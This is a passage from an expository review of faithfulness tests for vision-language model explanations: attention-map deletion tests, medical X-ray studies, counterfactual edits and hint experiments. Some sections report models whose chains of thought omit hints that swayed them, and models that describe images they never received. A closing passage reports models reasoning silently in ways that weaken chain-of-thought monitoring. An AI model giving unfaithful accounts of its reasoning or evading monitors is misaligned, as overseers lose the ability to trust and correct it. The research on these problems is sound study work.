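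Unlike an attention map, a record of such steps shows that the model processed an enlarged picture of a particular region, but it does not show that the answer depended on that picture. The original photograph is normally still in the input, so the model could ignore the crop, just as a model can ignore its own written reasoning. OpenAI also listed redundant image manipulations among the limitations of o3 and o4-mini, along with misread images and different lines of reasoning on repeated attempts.

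Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, point out that a rectangular crop can include irrelevant details and leaves out evidence spread across the picture, such as its dominant colour. Their system writes a sub-question, extracts a set of numbers from the image to help answer it, and writes down its conclusion, repeating these steps until it reaches a final answer. This avoids the limits of cropping and keeps the written steps readable. But the visual part of the reasoning is again a list of numbers, so a person still needs a map to see what the system took from the image.

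## Whether an attention map shows what the model used

If a model answers that a meal is unhealthy and its attention map highlights the sausage, most viewers will conclude that the sausage led to the answer. An attention weight only partly determines what a position contributes, so that conclusion needs evidence. Researchers have been testing such conclusions since 2019, first in networks that process text and more recently in vision-language models. Most tests change either the attention weights or the input and check whether the answer changes.

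### The debate of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classified texts, answered questions about them or judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the main experiments, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers for each word. It then used attention weights to combine these lists into one, from which it computed its output.

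The first test checked whether the attention weights agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient. The other was how much the output changed when Jain and Wallace removed the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which in its simplest form is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of word pairs that both measures put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. With three words there are three pairs, so agreeing on two of them gives 0.33.

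For the recurrent networks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. The average correlation between attention and word removal ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. A simpler network that processed each word separately had much higher correlations between attention and gradients, from 0.48 to 0.84. Gradients and word removal usually agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, so noise in the measure probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

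Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem was the recurrent network, which mixes information from different words before attention weights them. The weight on the position of "waste" in a film review therefore also covers information from other words, as it does in the upper layers of a transformer.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They found that a heatmap can change greatly while the answer stays the same. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the replacement highlighted "was", but the network's output did not change. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by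 a median of only 0.006.

For example, suppose mixing has left three words with similar values of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a summary of 2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.93. The brightest word in the heatmap changes from the first to the last, but the network receives almost the same number.

There were exceptions. When a network predicted diabetes from a patient's hospital record, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace thought this was because a few words in such records are almost conclusive.

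Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the replacement weights did not come from the trained network, which computes its weights from the text and might never produce the ones Jain and Wallace had found by searching. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not refute the first. For example, a review may contain two damning phrases, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict.

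They proposed stricter tests. In one, they gave every word the same weight. On some of the datasets the network did almost as well as before, so attention contributed little there, and those datasets could not show whether it explained anything. In another, they trained entire networks to imitate the original outputs with different attention weights. They succeeded, but when the weights differed from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had, the outputs changed more than in Jain and Wallace's test. They also transferred the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network generally did better with those weights than with weights it had learned itself.

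Jain and Wallace showed that more than one heatmap is compatible with a recurrent network's answer, so a heatmap alone does not prove that the highlighted words were responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention weights are not arbitrary and contain information about which words matter for a task. The two results are compatible, but neither settles whether the answer to a particular input depended on the part that a map highlights. The direct way to find out is to change that part of the input.

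### How a deletion test works

A *deletion test* hides the region that a map highlights and runs the model again. It then checks whether the answer changes more often than when it hides a random region of the same size. For the hot dog, the test could paint a grey rectangle over the sausage. If the model's "no" had depended on the paper tray, the answer would probably stay the same.

The result for a set of images is the difference between two rates:

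$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{highlighted region hidden}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{random region hidden})$$

If hiding the highlighted regions changes 40 answers in 100 and hiding random regions changes 10, the effect is 30 percentage points. The 40 alone would be hard to interpret, because covering any part of a picture can change some answers.

A more detailed deletion test hides one region after another and tracks the model's confidence. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) applied this test to a specialised network with attention between parts of a picture. Confidence fell fastest when the most-attended parts were hidden first and slowest when the least-attended parts were hidden first. Hiding the most-attended parts lowered confidence about five times as much as hiding random ones. Attention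 weights can therefore pass a deletion test in at least some networks.

A map can also fail the test for reasons that have little to do with its quality. If the photograph shows two hot dogs, hiding either one leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. If the model hardly uses the image, hiding any part of it will have little effect. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that removing a substantial fraction of the image information from vision-language models lowered their scores only very slightly on a widely used benchmark for whether models report objects that aren't in the image.

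A grey rectangle can also make a map look better than it is. It is unusual in a photograph, so the model may change its answer because the picture looks strange. Researchers therefore often repeat the test with blurring, or edit the picture so that it still looks natural.

The test can also be too easy to pass. If the question is "What colour is the cup?", hiding the cup will stop almost any model from answering correctly, so someone who knew nothing about the model could pass the test by drawing a circle around the cup. Passing shows that the answer depends on the marked region, which is a large part of what a viewer wants to know, but it does not show that the map was derived from the calculation that led to the answer.

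### Attention maps on chest X-rays

When a model answers "enlarged heart", a heatmap that is bright over the heart may reassure a doctor. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether doctors should trust such maps. They studied the original version of MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, and two versions with extra training, one in a few layers and the other in all of them. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, which specialises in chest X-rays, and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

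For most of the models, they divided each X-ray into a 16-by-16 grid, covered the 256 squares one at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer over the alternative fell each time. This gave them a map of the squares the answer depended on, and they used rank correlation to compare it with the attention map. If the attention map is faithful, the correlation should be clearly positive.

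| Model | Correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a square |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, extra training in a few layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, extra training in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The negative values are so close to zero that they indicate almost no relationship, not a reversed one. LLaVA-RAD's positive value is no better evidence of faithfulness, because the model hardly used the X-rays. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and hiding squares made very little difference.

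More elaborate maps did not solve the problem. For the MedGemma models, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared maps from several methods with the size of each square's effect on the answer, regardless of whether the square supported or opposed it. The correlations were between −0.18 and −0.28 for attention rollout, attention multiplied by gradients, and a method based on gradients alone.

On a second set of 300 questions, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive, from 0.053 to 0.061. The sign differed between the two datasets, but on both, a doctor could learn almost nothing from the attention map about which squares had affected the answer.

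The maps also misrepresented how much the models used the relevant anatomy. For the original MedGemma, the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings contained 14.8% of the measured effect but only 8.7% of the attention, so the model depended on those areas more than its map showed. For Qwen3-VL, the boxes contained 3.1% of the effect but 19.8% of the attention, so a doctor reading the map would have overestimated how much the model relied on the finding.

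A separate test compared the maps with detailed outlines that radiologists had drawn on 643 images. No method put more than 22% of a VLM's map inside the outlines. The best VLM reached 21.4%, but DenseNet, an ordinary X-ray classifier used as a control, reached almost the same figure, 20.9%. DenseNet and a second classifier passed because their maps fitted the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. Several of the VLM maps also beat shuffled ones, so this test separates the two kinds of model less clearly than a reader might conclude from the 22% figure.

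The comparison with hidden squares is the stronger evidence against the maps, but Sadanandan and Behzadan report it only for the VLMs, so it is unclear how well the classifiers' maps would have done. Hiding one square also understates the importance of anything that spans several squares, such as an enlarged heart, because the neighbouring squares still show it.

The kind of attention map matters too. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged all the heads in layers 10 to 20. Wahba and colleagues found that heads chosen by their estimated effect on a word influence it more than heads chosen by other criteria. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested only VLMs with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Their results are good evidence against trusting the usual averaged map from a small medical VLM, but weaker evidence about other maps and larger models.

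A model can depend on the right region of an image even when no attention map is available. One example is CheXagent, an X-ray model that does not expose the weights needed to make a map. On one dataset, hiding the regions radiologists had boxed affected its answers much more than hiding random boxes did, but on the other the effect was not clearly larger.

Comparing maps with radiologists' boxes has a basic weakness because the model may have based its answer on something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, removed such cases. They began with questions a model had answered correctly and used an image editor to erase the finding from the marked region. They kept a case only if this edit reversed the answer and editing the rest of the X-ray did not. This left 3,940 cases in which the model's answer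 demonstrably depended on the marked region.

They then tested 11 ways of making maps on six open VLMs, turning each map into a box and measuring its overlap with the marked region. They divided the area covered by both by the area covered by either, so a perfect match would score 100%. On the dataset where the methods did best, attention rollout averaged 2.7% and a map taken from attention heads averaged 15.9%. Gradient-weighted attention reached 39.2%, about what a box around the entire X-ray would have scored. Its boxes contained 99.9% of the marked area but consisted mostly of unmarked area.

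Xiong and colleagues did better with their method, MedFocus, which does not use attention weights. It locates named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung, covers each in turn, and reports which one, when covered, most reduces the probability of what the model wrote. Its overlap was 54.3% on the same dataset, but 14.9% on the hardest of the three. So even measuring each region's effect directly may not pinpoint the evidence when the candidate regions are as large as a lung.

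### A sharp map is not a sign of a correct answer

People may also take a neat map as a sign that the answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how widely the attention spread over the image and how many separate bright areas it formed.

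Neither measure predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of bright areas and −0.012 for the spread. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for the same number of examples, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

In one case, PaliGemma's attention formed a single compact area on a dog, but the model wrongly answered that the dog was not wearing a collar. In another, LLaVA's attention formed three separate bright areas on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92%. Scattered attention can also accompany a correct answer, mostly when the question is about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

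Several other papers found that attention is similar for right and wrong output:

- *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave nearly identical amounts of attention to objects in the picture and objects it had invented.
- *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared attention on the region needed for the answer with attention on background areas of the same size. The results for correct and incorrect answers overlapped.
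- *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deep layers of VLMs often focused on the right evidence even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting this evidence for the model improved its answers.

These results concern correctness, not faithfulness. If PaliGemma used the image region around the dog's neck but failed to recognise the collar, a map that highlights the dog shows accurately where the mistake occurred. That map could help a developer, but it would mislead a user who took its sharpness as a sign of reliability.

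Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, and they concluded that attention is necessary for extracting information from the image. But they report no comparison with hiding a random 30%. Losing almost a third of the image would probably cause some of the drop whichever patches were hidden, so the test is weak evidence that the map picked the right ones.

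Attention did contain some information about correctness, though people could not see it. Mann and colleagues trained a network to separate LLaVA's right answers from its wrong ones using the attention maps of all 32 layers. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the network would score the right one higher 72.5% of the time. A similar classifier that used the model's internal numbers from a single layer would do so 95.6% of the time. Those internal numbers are a much better source than a heatmap for a warning that an answer may be wrong.

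### Attention maps that pass

The clearest evidence that an attention map can show what a model used comes from Zhu and colleagues' system, which breaks a question into sub-questions and extracts information from the image for each. They tested it on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine details and the relative positions of objects. Hiding the regions that the attention map marked as most important cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%.

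That is a difference of 41 percentage points, and this test included the random comparison that Mann and colleagues' test lacked. However, the map shows attention weights inside a separate component that Zhu and colleagues added to extract image information, not those in a VLM's ordinary attention heads. Training also rewarded correct answers more when the map resembled one that another model had produced for the same sub-question. The system therefore learned to highlight the regions that its sub-questions were about.

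V* Bench is also a favourable setting for a deletion test, because a question about the colour of a small object can't be answered reliably once the object is hidden. The result shows that the map finds regions needed for the answer. It is less clear that the model used those regions through the added component, because the language model also receives the original image, and the masking hid the regions from both the component and the language model.

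Ordinary attention may also do well on some kinds of image. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about charts. They combined the attention from all heads and layers of the language model and report that a deletion test confirmed that the maps were faithful. Charts may be a relatively easy case because the height of one bar often appears nowhere else in the picture, so hiding it leaves the model with no substitute.

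*Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this variation. According to the summary in *AnswerMap* (2026), the faithfulness of attention differs from one input to another, and often no single attended region is necessary. This would help explain why the published results disagree. For example, a model may be able to recognise a bicycle from either wheel, in which case hiding one wheel will not change its answer even if the model used both.

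A method that passes tests on average may still give a misleading map of a particular user's photograph. To check, the user would have to hide the highlighted region in that photograph and ask the question again.

### Asking the model about strips of the image

*AnswerMap* makes a heatmap without using attention weights. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip on its own, and asks whether the strip contains what the query describes. If the query is "a truck on a snow bank", the model gets the same yes-or-no question about each of the 16 strips.

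Instead of a written reply, the method uses the scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", which softmax turns into a probability $p$ of "yes" for each strip. Each cell of the map lies where a row $i$ and a column $j$ cross, and its brightness is the product of their two probabilities:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

If an image has two rows and two columns, with probabilities of 0.1 for the upper row, 0.9 for the lower row, 0.8 for the left column and 0.2 for the right column, the lower left cell gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The lower right cell gets 0.18, the upper left 0.08 and the upper right 0.02.

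An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for hiding each cell in turn. The method needs only the probabilities of two words, so it works for some commercial models whose internal numbers are secret. *AnswerMap* demonstrates it on GPT-6-sol through OpenAI's API.

The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B. For each method, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly, covered the eight brightest of the 64 cells with grey, and asked the questions again. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

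| Cells hidden | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest in *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Largest effect when hidden one at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Brightest in gradient-weighted attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Brightest in the attention map of the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Brightest in attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, the attention map did better than chance, but it missed most of the regions whose removal would have changed the answer. On GQA, it did no better than randomly chosen cells. The researchers had compared all the layers on another dataset and used the best one, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain these results. They did not single out localisation heads, which might have done better. Weighting the attention by gradients raised the score considerably on both datasets, as one would expect if much of the raw attention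 lies on patches that don't affect the answer.

Replacing the grey squares with blur hardly changed the TextVQA results. *AnswerMap*'s advantage over hiding cells one at a time was smaller in larger models. In the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, it changed 45.8% of the answers, compared with 45.0% for hiding single cells. Its main advantage in that model is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

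A second test asked the model to point to an object and checked whether the map was bright at that point. For Qwen3-VL-4B, *AnswerMap* ranked the chosen cell above a random one 82% of the time. The attention map did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, though it reached 63% on the 8-billion-parameter version. This test measures whether two of the model's outputs agree, so it is weaker evidence about the original answer than the deletion test.

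*AnswerMap* explains an answer only indirectly. It records the model's replies to 16 new questions, each about one strip of the picture shown alone, so it shows where the model can find the thing in the query, but the original answer may have come from somewhere else. If a model guessed a shop's name from the goods in the window, for example, the map might still be bright over the sign. The paper presents dependence on the image as guaranteed because the strips differ only in their content, but this guarantee applies to the map, not to the answer the model had already given.

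If the model guessed the answer without reading the sign, hiding the sign would reveal this, because the answer would stay the same. The deletion result therefore matters more than the design of the map, although a question about writing is hard to answer once the writing is gone. The method did well at finding the regions with writing, while ordinary attention did badly even at this relatively easy task.

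The strips can also help locate the cause of a mistake. When the model's answer included an object that wasn't in the picture, hiding the region that *AnswerMap* highlighted changed the answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a random region. So many of these errors depended on something in a particular place, perhaps an object with a similar shape, and a user could inspect that place. The map is less reliable when a query matches two objects in different rows and columns, because it also highlights the two empty places where their strips cross.

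## Whether a written explanation gives the model's reasons

Hiding part of a picture can test a heatmap, but a written explanation is more specific. For example, a VLM might answer "no" when asked whether a meal is healthy, and explain that the sausage is processed meat. Because training rewards sentences that people are likely to write or approve of, the VLM would probably give this explanation whether its answer depended on the sausage or on the paper tray underneath.

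Suppose a model's explanations cite the sausage in 95% of the cases where the sausage produced the answer, and in 90% of the cases where the tray produced it. An explanation that cites the sausage then multiplies the odds in favour of the sausage by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who thought the two causes equally likely should now give the sausage a probability of about 51%.

Models can also write fluently about evidence they never received. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which models wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not been given, along with reasoning about them.

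### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can detect an incomplete explanation by giving the model a reason to favor an answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "A" more often for new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern.

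In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced the model, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

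The chains of thought that left out the hint may still have contained steps the model actually used, but a reader could not tell from the text alone that the hint had changed the answer.

Reasoning models may still give more faithful explanations than earlier models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Feng and colleagues in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. The study used a single set of questions and tested only hints that invited the model to agree with someone. Explanations seem to be less faithful when the cue is in an image. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that VLMs rarely mentioned biasing cues in an image, compared with cues in the text.

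Hint tests also become less informative with newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that these models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to check. When a model ignores the hint, there is no influence for its explanation to mention, so the test gives no information about how faithful its other explanations are. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

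### Editing the evidence that an explanation cites

A *counterfactual test* changes something the explanation cites, instead of planting a hint, and checks whether the answer and the explanation respond consistently. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic version for images, called EDCT.

In the main example, a vision-language model answered a question about a racket and gave the strings of its hitting surface as the reason. An image editor then replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model gave the same answer and cited the strings again, although they were no longer there. A deletion test would have hidden the racket, so it could not have tested the strings separately.

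The procedure has four steps:

1. **Extract.** The software asks the VLM the question and then asks for the reason in the same conversation. A separate language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites.
2. **Edit.** The language model writes an instruction to change one feature and keep everything else, and an image editor carries it out.
3. **Verify.** Other software finds the object, traces its outline and compares the two pictures. More than 10% of the pixels inside the outline must have changed, and less than 30% of those outside it. A failed edit gets one more attempt before the software drops it.
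4. **Ask again.** The VLM receives the edited picture and the same question, without being told about the edit. A language model acting as judge then gives two scores.

The first score, $A_i$, is 1 if the new answer fits the edited picture and 0 if it does not. The second, $E_i$, is 1 if the new explanation rests on things that are still in the picture. Over $k$ edits, the joint score is

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i E_i$$

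The formula multiplies the two, so a model that corrects its answer but still cites the missing strings scores zero for that edit. Ding and colleagues tested 300 cases, with at most two edits per explanation, the second made on top of the first. The questions covered everyday photographs, driving scenes and the arrangement of objects in space.

| Model | Answer fits, first edit | Explanation fits, first edit | Joint score, all edits |
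|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

All six models did better on answers than on explanations, so some of them updated the answer while still citing evidence that the edit had removed. Spatial questions were the hardest for every model, with joint scores between 0.22 and 0.43.

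Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini's score varied by about 0.04 from run to run and fell from about 0.60 to about 0.54 when GPT-5.2 took over the judging and feature extraction. The judging was fairly reliable. Two people scored 100 of the edits by hand and agreed on 88, and the software matched them on 83 of those 88. However, Ding and colleagues chose cases that were sensitive to this kind of edit, so the scores do not measure how often explanations fail in ordinary use. Also, none of the six models tested is among today's leading models.

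### Legitimate unchanged answers and uninformative passes

An edit does not always have to change the answer. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still the right answer because the tyres and windscreen are enough to identify it. The new explanation may mention that the headlights are missing or rely on the other features, but it fails if it cites the headlights as evidence again.

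This allowance is fair, but it also lets some unfaithful explanations pass. For example, a model might call a meal unhealthy and give the sausage and chips as its reasons, when its answer depended on the paper tray. If the editor turns the sausage into a carrot, the model still answers "no" because the tray is still there, but its explanation now mentions only the chips. Both scores are 1, even though neither explanation mentioned the tray.

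A very capable model could also pass simply because it answers correctly and gives a true justification for any picture. It would do so before and after the edit, however it arrived at its answers. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency.

Failures are more informative, but they can have different causes. In one test, a model answered "rugby" and cited the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model again answered "rugby" "due to the distinctive ball shape", and described the ball as oval. It may have inferred the sport from the rest of the scene and added the ball as a conventional reason. Or the rest of the scene may have led it to process the round ball as oval, in which case the explanation is false about the picture but may be faithful to what the model computed. EDCT counts both cases as failures, so its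 score mixes an explanation's faithfulness with its correctness about the picture.

### Predicting the effect of missing evidence

A model's explanation of its answer often implies how it would answer given other inputs. If the explanation is that the poster alone was enough to determine a film's genre, then the plot summary should not change the model's answer. Javadov and colleagues turned such claims into predictions they could check.

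The researchers gave a model one of two inputs, such as a film poster without the plot summary. The model named the film's genres, stated which genres it would name if it also had the summary, and chose between two statements about whether the poster was enough to determine them. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the first. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks, withholding each input in turn, which made 80 settings in all.

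| Task | Predicted changes (median) | Actual changes (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a poster and a plot summary | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network, as a picture and as text | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, with six camera views split into two sets | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is odd or even, as a picture and as text | 0% | 7.4% |

In 78 of the 80 settings, restoring the missing input changed more answers than the model had predicted. In the other two, it changed none. The film figure is partly due to strict scoring, which counted adding a single genre as a change, but the median was still 62.9% under a looser rule.

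For the network and function tasks, the models reasonably predicted that their answers would not change, since the picture and the text contained the same information. Their answers changed anyway because they could not read both versions equally well, which their predictions had not taken into account.

The low predictions for films count less against the models than they seem to. A model that has not been given the summary cannot determine which genre the summary would add, so repeating its current answer may be its best guess. The prompt also described repeating the answer as the expected choice if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this cue for two of the models, those models' median prediction for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The gap persisted in most settings, but its size depends on the prompt's wording.

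Asking whether the evidence was enough is a fairer test, because a model can correctly label a poster inconclusive without access to the summary. On films, models that called the evidence insufficient were usually right. In the median setting, restoring the input changed 77.6% of those answers. But models rarely gave this warning. In the median setting, they had flagged only 13.9% of the answers that changed and had called the evidence sufficient for the rest. On the driving questions, the median setting flagged 58.6% of the changed answers, so a driver who relied on the model's assurances would still miss about four in ten of the cases where more information changed the answer.

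The driving task included labels showing which camera views contained the evidence for each answer. When a model said it had relied on only one set of views, it named the labelled set 97.3% of the time. When only one set reproduced the model's answer, it was the labelled set 86.9% of the time. The models' descriptions therefore matched the labels more often than their behaviour did, as one would expect if training favours sensible reasons.

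Nemitz and colleagues found a similar gap with a much simpler task. They showed five VLMs black-and-white line drawings with some pixels coloured in, and asked how much of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour. GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50% for an apple and described the apple as predominantly white, but still called it red. For objects with a familiar colour, its answers contradicted its stated threshold in nearly 60% of cases. Contradictions were much less common for shapes without a usual colour.

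People's labels did not match their stated rules exactly either. Those who stated a threshold before the task gave about 60% on average, but their labels implied a threshold of about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. The VLMs could estimate the coverage accurately, so this mistake does not explain why they violated their stated rules.

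### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which starts from the idea that someone who knows a model's real criteria should be better at predicting its other answers. The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, including medical records, staff records and moral dilemmas. In the medical and business data, paired cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

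One of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer the other case, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, accuracy has risen by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 30%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The results were similar when the predictors saw the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

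A model's own explanations are only slightly more useful here than another model's. Substituting another model's explanations lowered the score from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5, so the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the predictive value seems to come from stating good reasons for the answer, which similar models tend to share. The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points suggests that a model has some access to its own process.

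The average also includes bad cases. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would drive on.

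These findings are compatible with those of Javadov and colleagues, because an explanation can identify several features that matter to a model and still exaggerate how completely they settle the answer. The tasks also differed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used short written descriptions with a choice between two answers, and the explanations concerned features the model had been shown, whereas Javadov and colleagues withheld a whole poster or text and asked about its effect. Even the best score of 37% falls nearly two-thirds short of the possible improvement, which leaves ample room for systematic mistakes about missing evidence.

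Explanations also helped more on some subjects than others, providing 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, averaged over the models. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions cannot be fully predictable. For two models whose randomness the researchers measured, the highest possible scores were 78% and 91%, compared with actual scores of about 35%.

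### Self-consistency and internal causes

All of these tests compare a model's written outputs with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure whether the outputs are consistent, while faithfulness concerns the process that produced them. Javadov and colleagues cite this objection and make no claim about internal computation.

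Suppose a model adds 47 and 38, answers 85, and explains that it added 7 and 8 and carried the one. If someone tests this explanation by changing 38 to 39, the model answers 86 and still describes the carrying correctly. It would do the same with any pair of numbers, but internally it might estimate the rough size of the total and work out the last digit separately, without carrying anything.

For some purposes, it would not matter if the explanation came from a different process than the model's decision. A patient who asks whether the diagnosis would be different without the high blood pressure is asking about the model's behaviour, and a self-consistent explanation can answer that. A developer who needs to know how the model will act in unfamiliar situations has more reason to worry, because two processes that agree on every tested case may disagree on the next one.

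Researchers can learn somewhat more about what caused an answer by changing the written reasoning. According to *Lie to Me*, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them. If a mistake in a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step, but this does not show what it did depend on.

Asking for an explanation can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In the open models Javadov and colleagues tested, requesting a self-report lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and by 18.4 points on the network task when the model had both inputs. When they repeated their comparison with the same prompt on both sides, the gap remained. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which alter the input, are unsuitable for self-explanations.

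Tests of written reasoning cannot examine steps that a model never wrote down, and models can now do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was able in the institute's tests to solve maths problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without written working, compared with problems that would take about 6 minutes for earlier models. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

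## Whether the words and the map describe the same reasoning

The sentence and the heatmap in an explanation may come from different computations, even though the explanation looks better supported when both point to the sausage. The map that PJ-X showed its users came from the network that wrote the sentence, not the one that chose the answer. A VLM computes new attention weights for every word piece it writes. If training pushes both the words and the map towards evidence that people find sensible, the two will often agree regardless of what the answer depended on.

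### Four combinations of text and map

Suppose a model says the hot dog is not a healthy meal, and its answer depended on either the sausage or the paper tray.

| Faithful part | Answer depended on | Text cites | Map highlights | Viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and map | Sausage | Sausage | Sausage | Agreement |
| Text only | Sausage | Sausage | Tray | Conflict |
| Map only | Tray | Sausage | Tray | Conflict |
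| Neither | Tray | Sausage | Sausage | Agreement |

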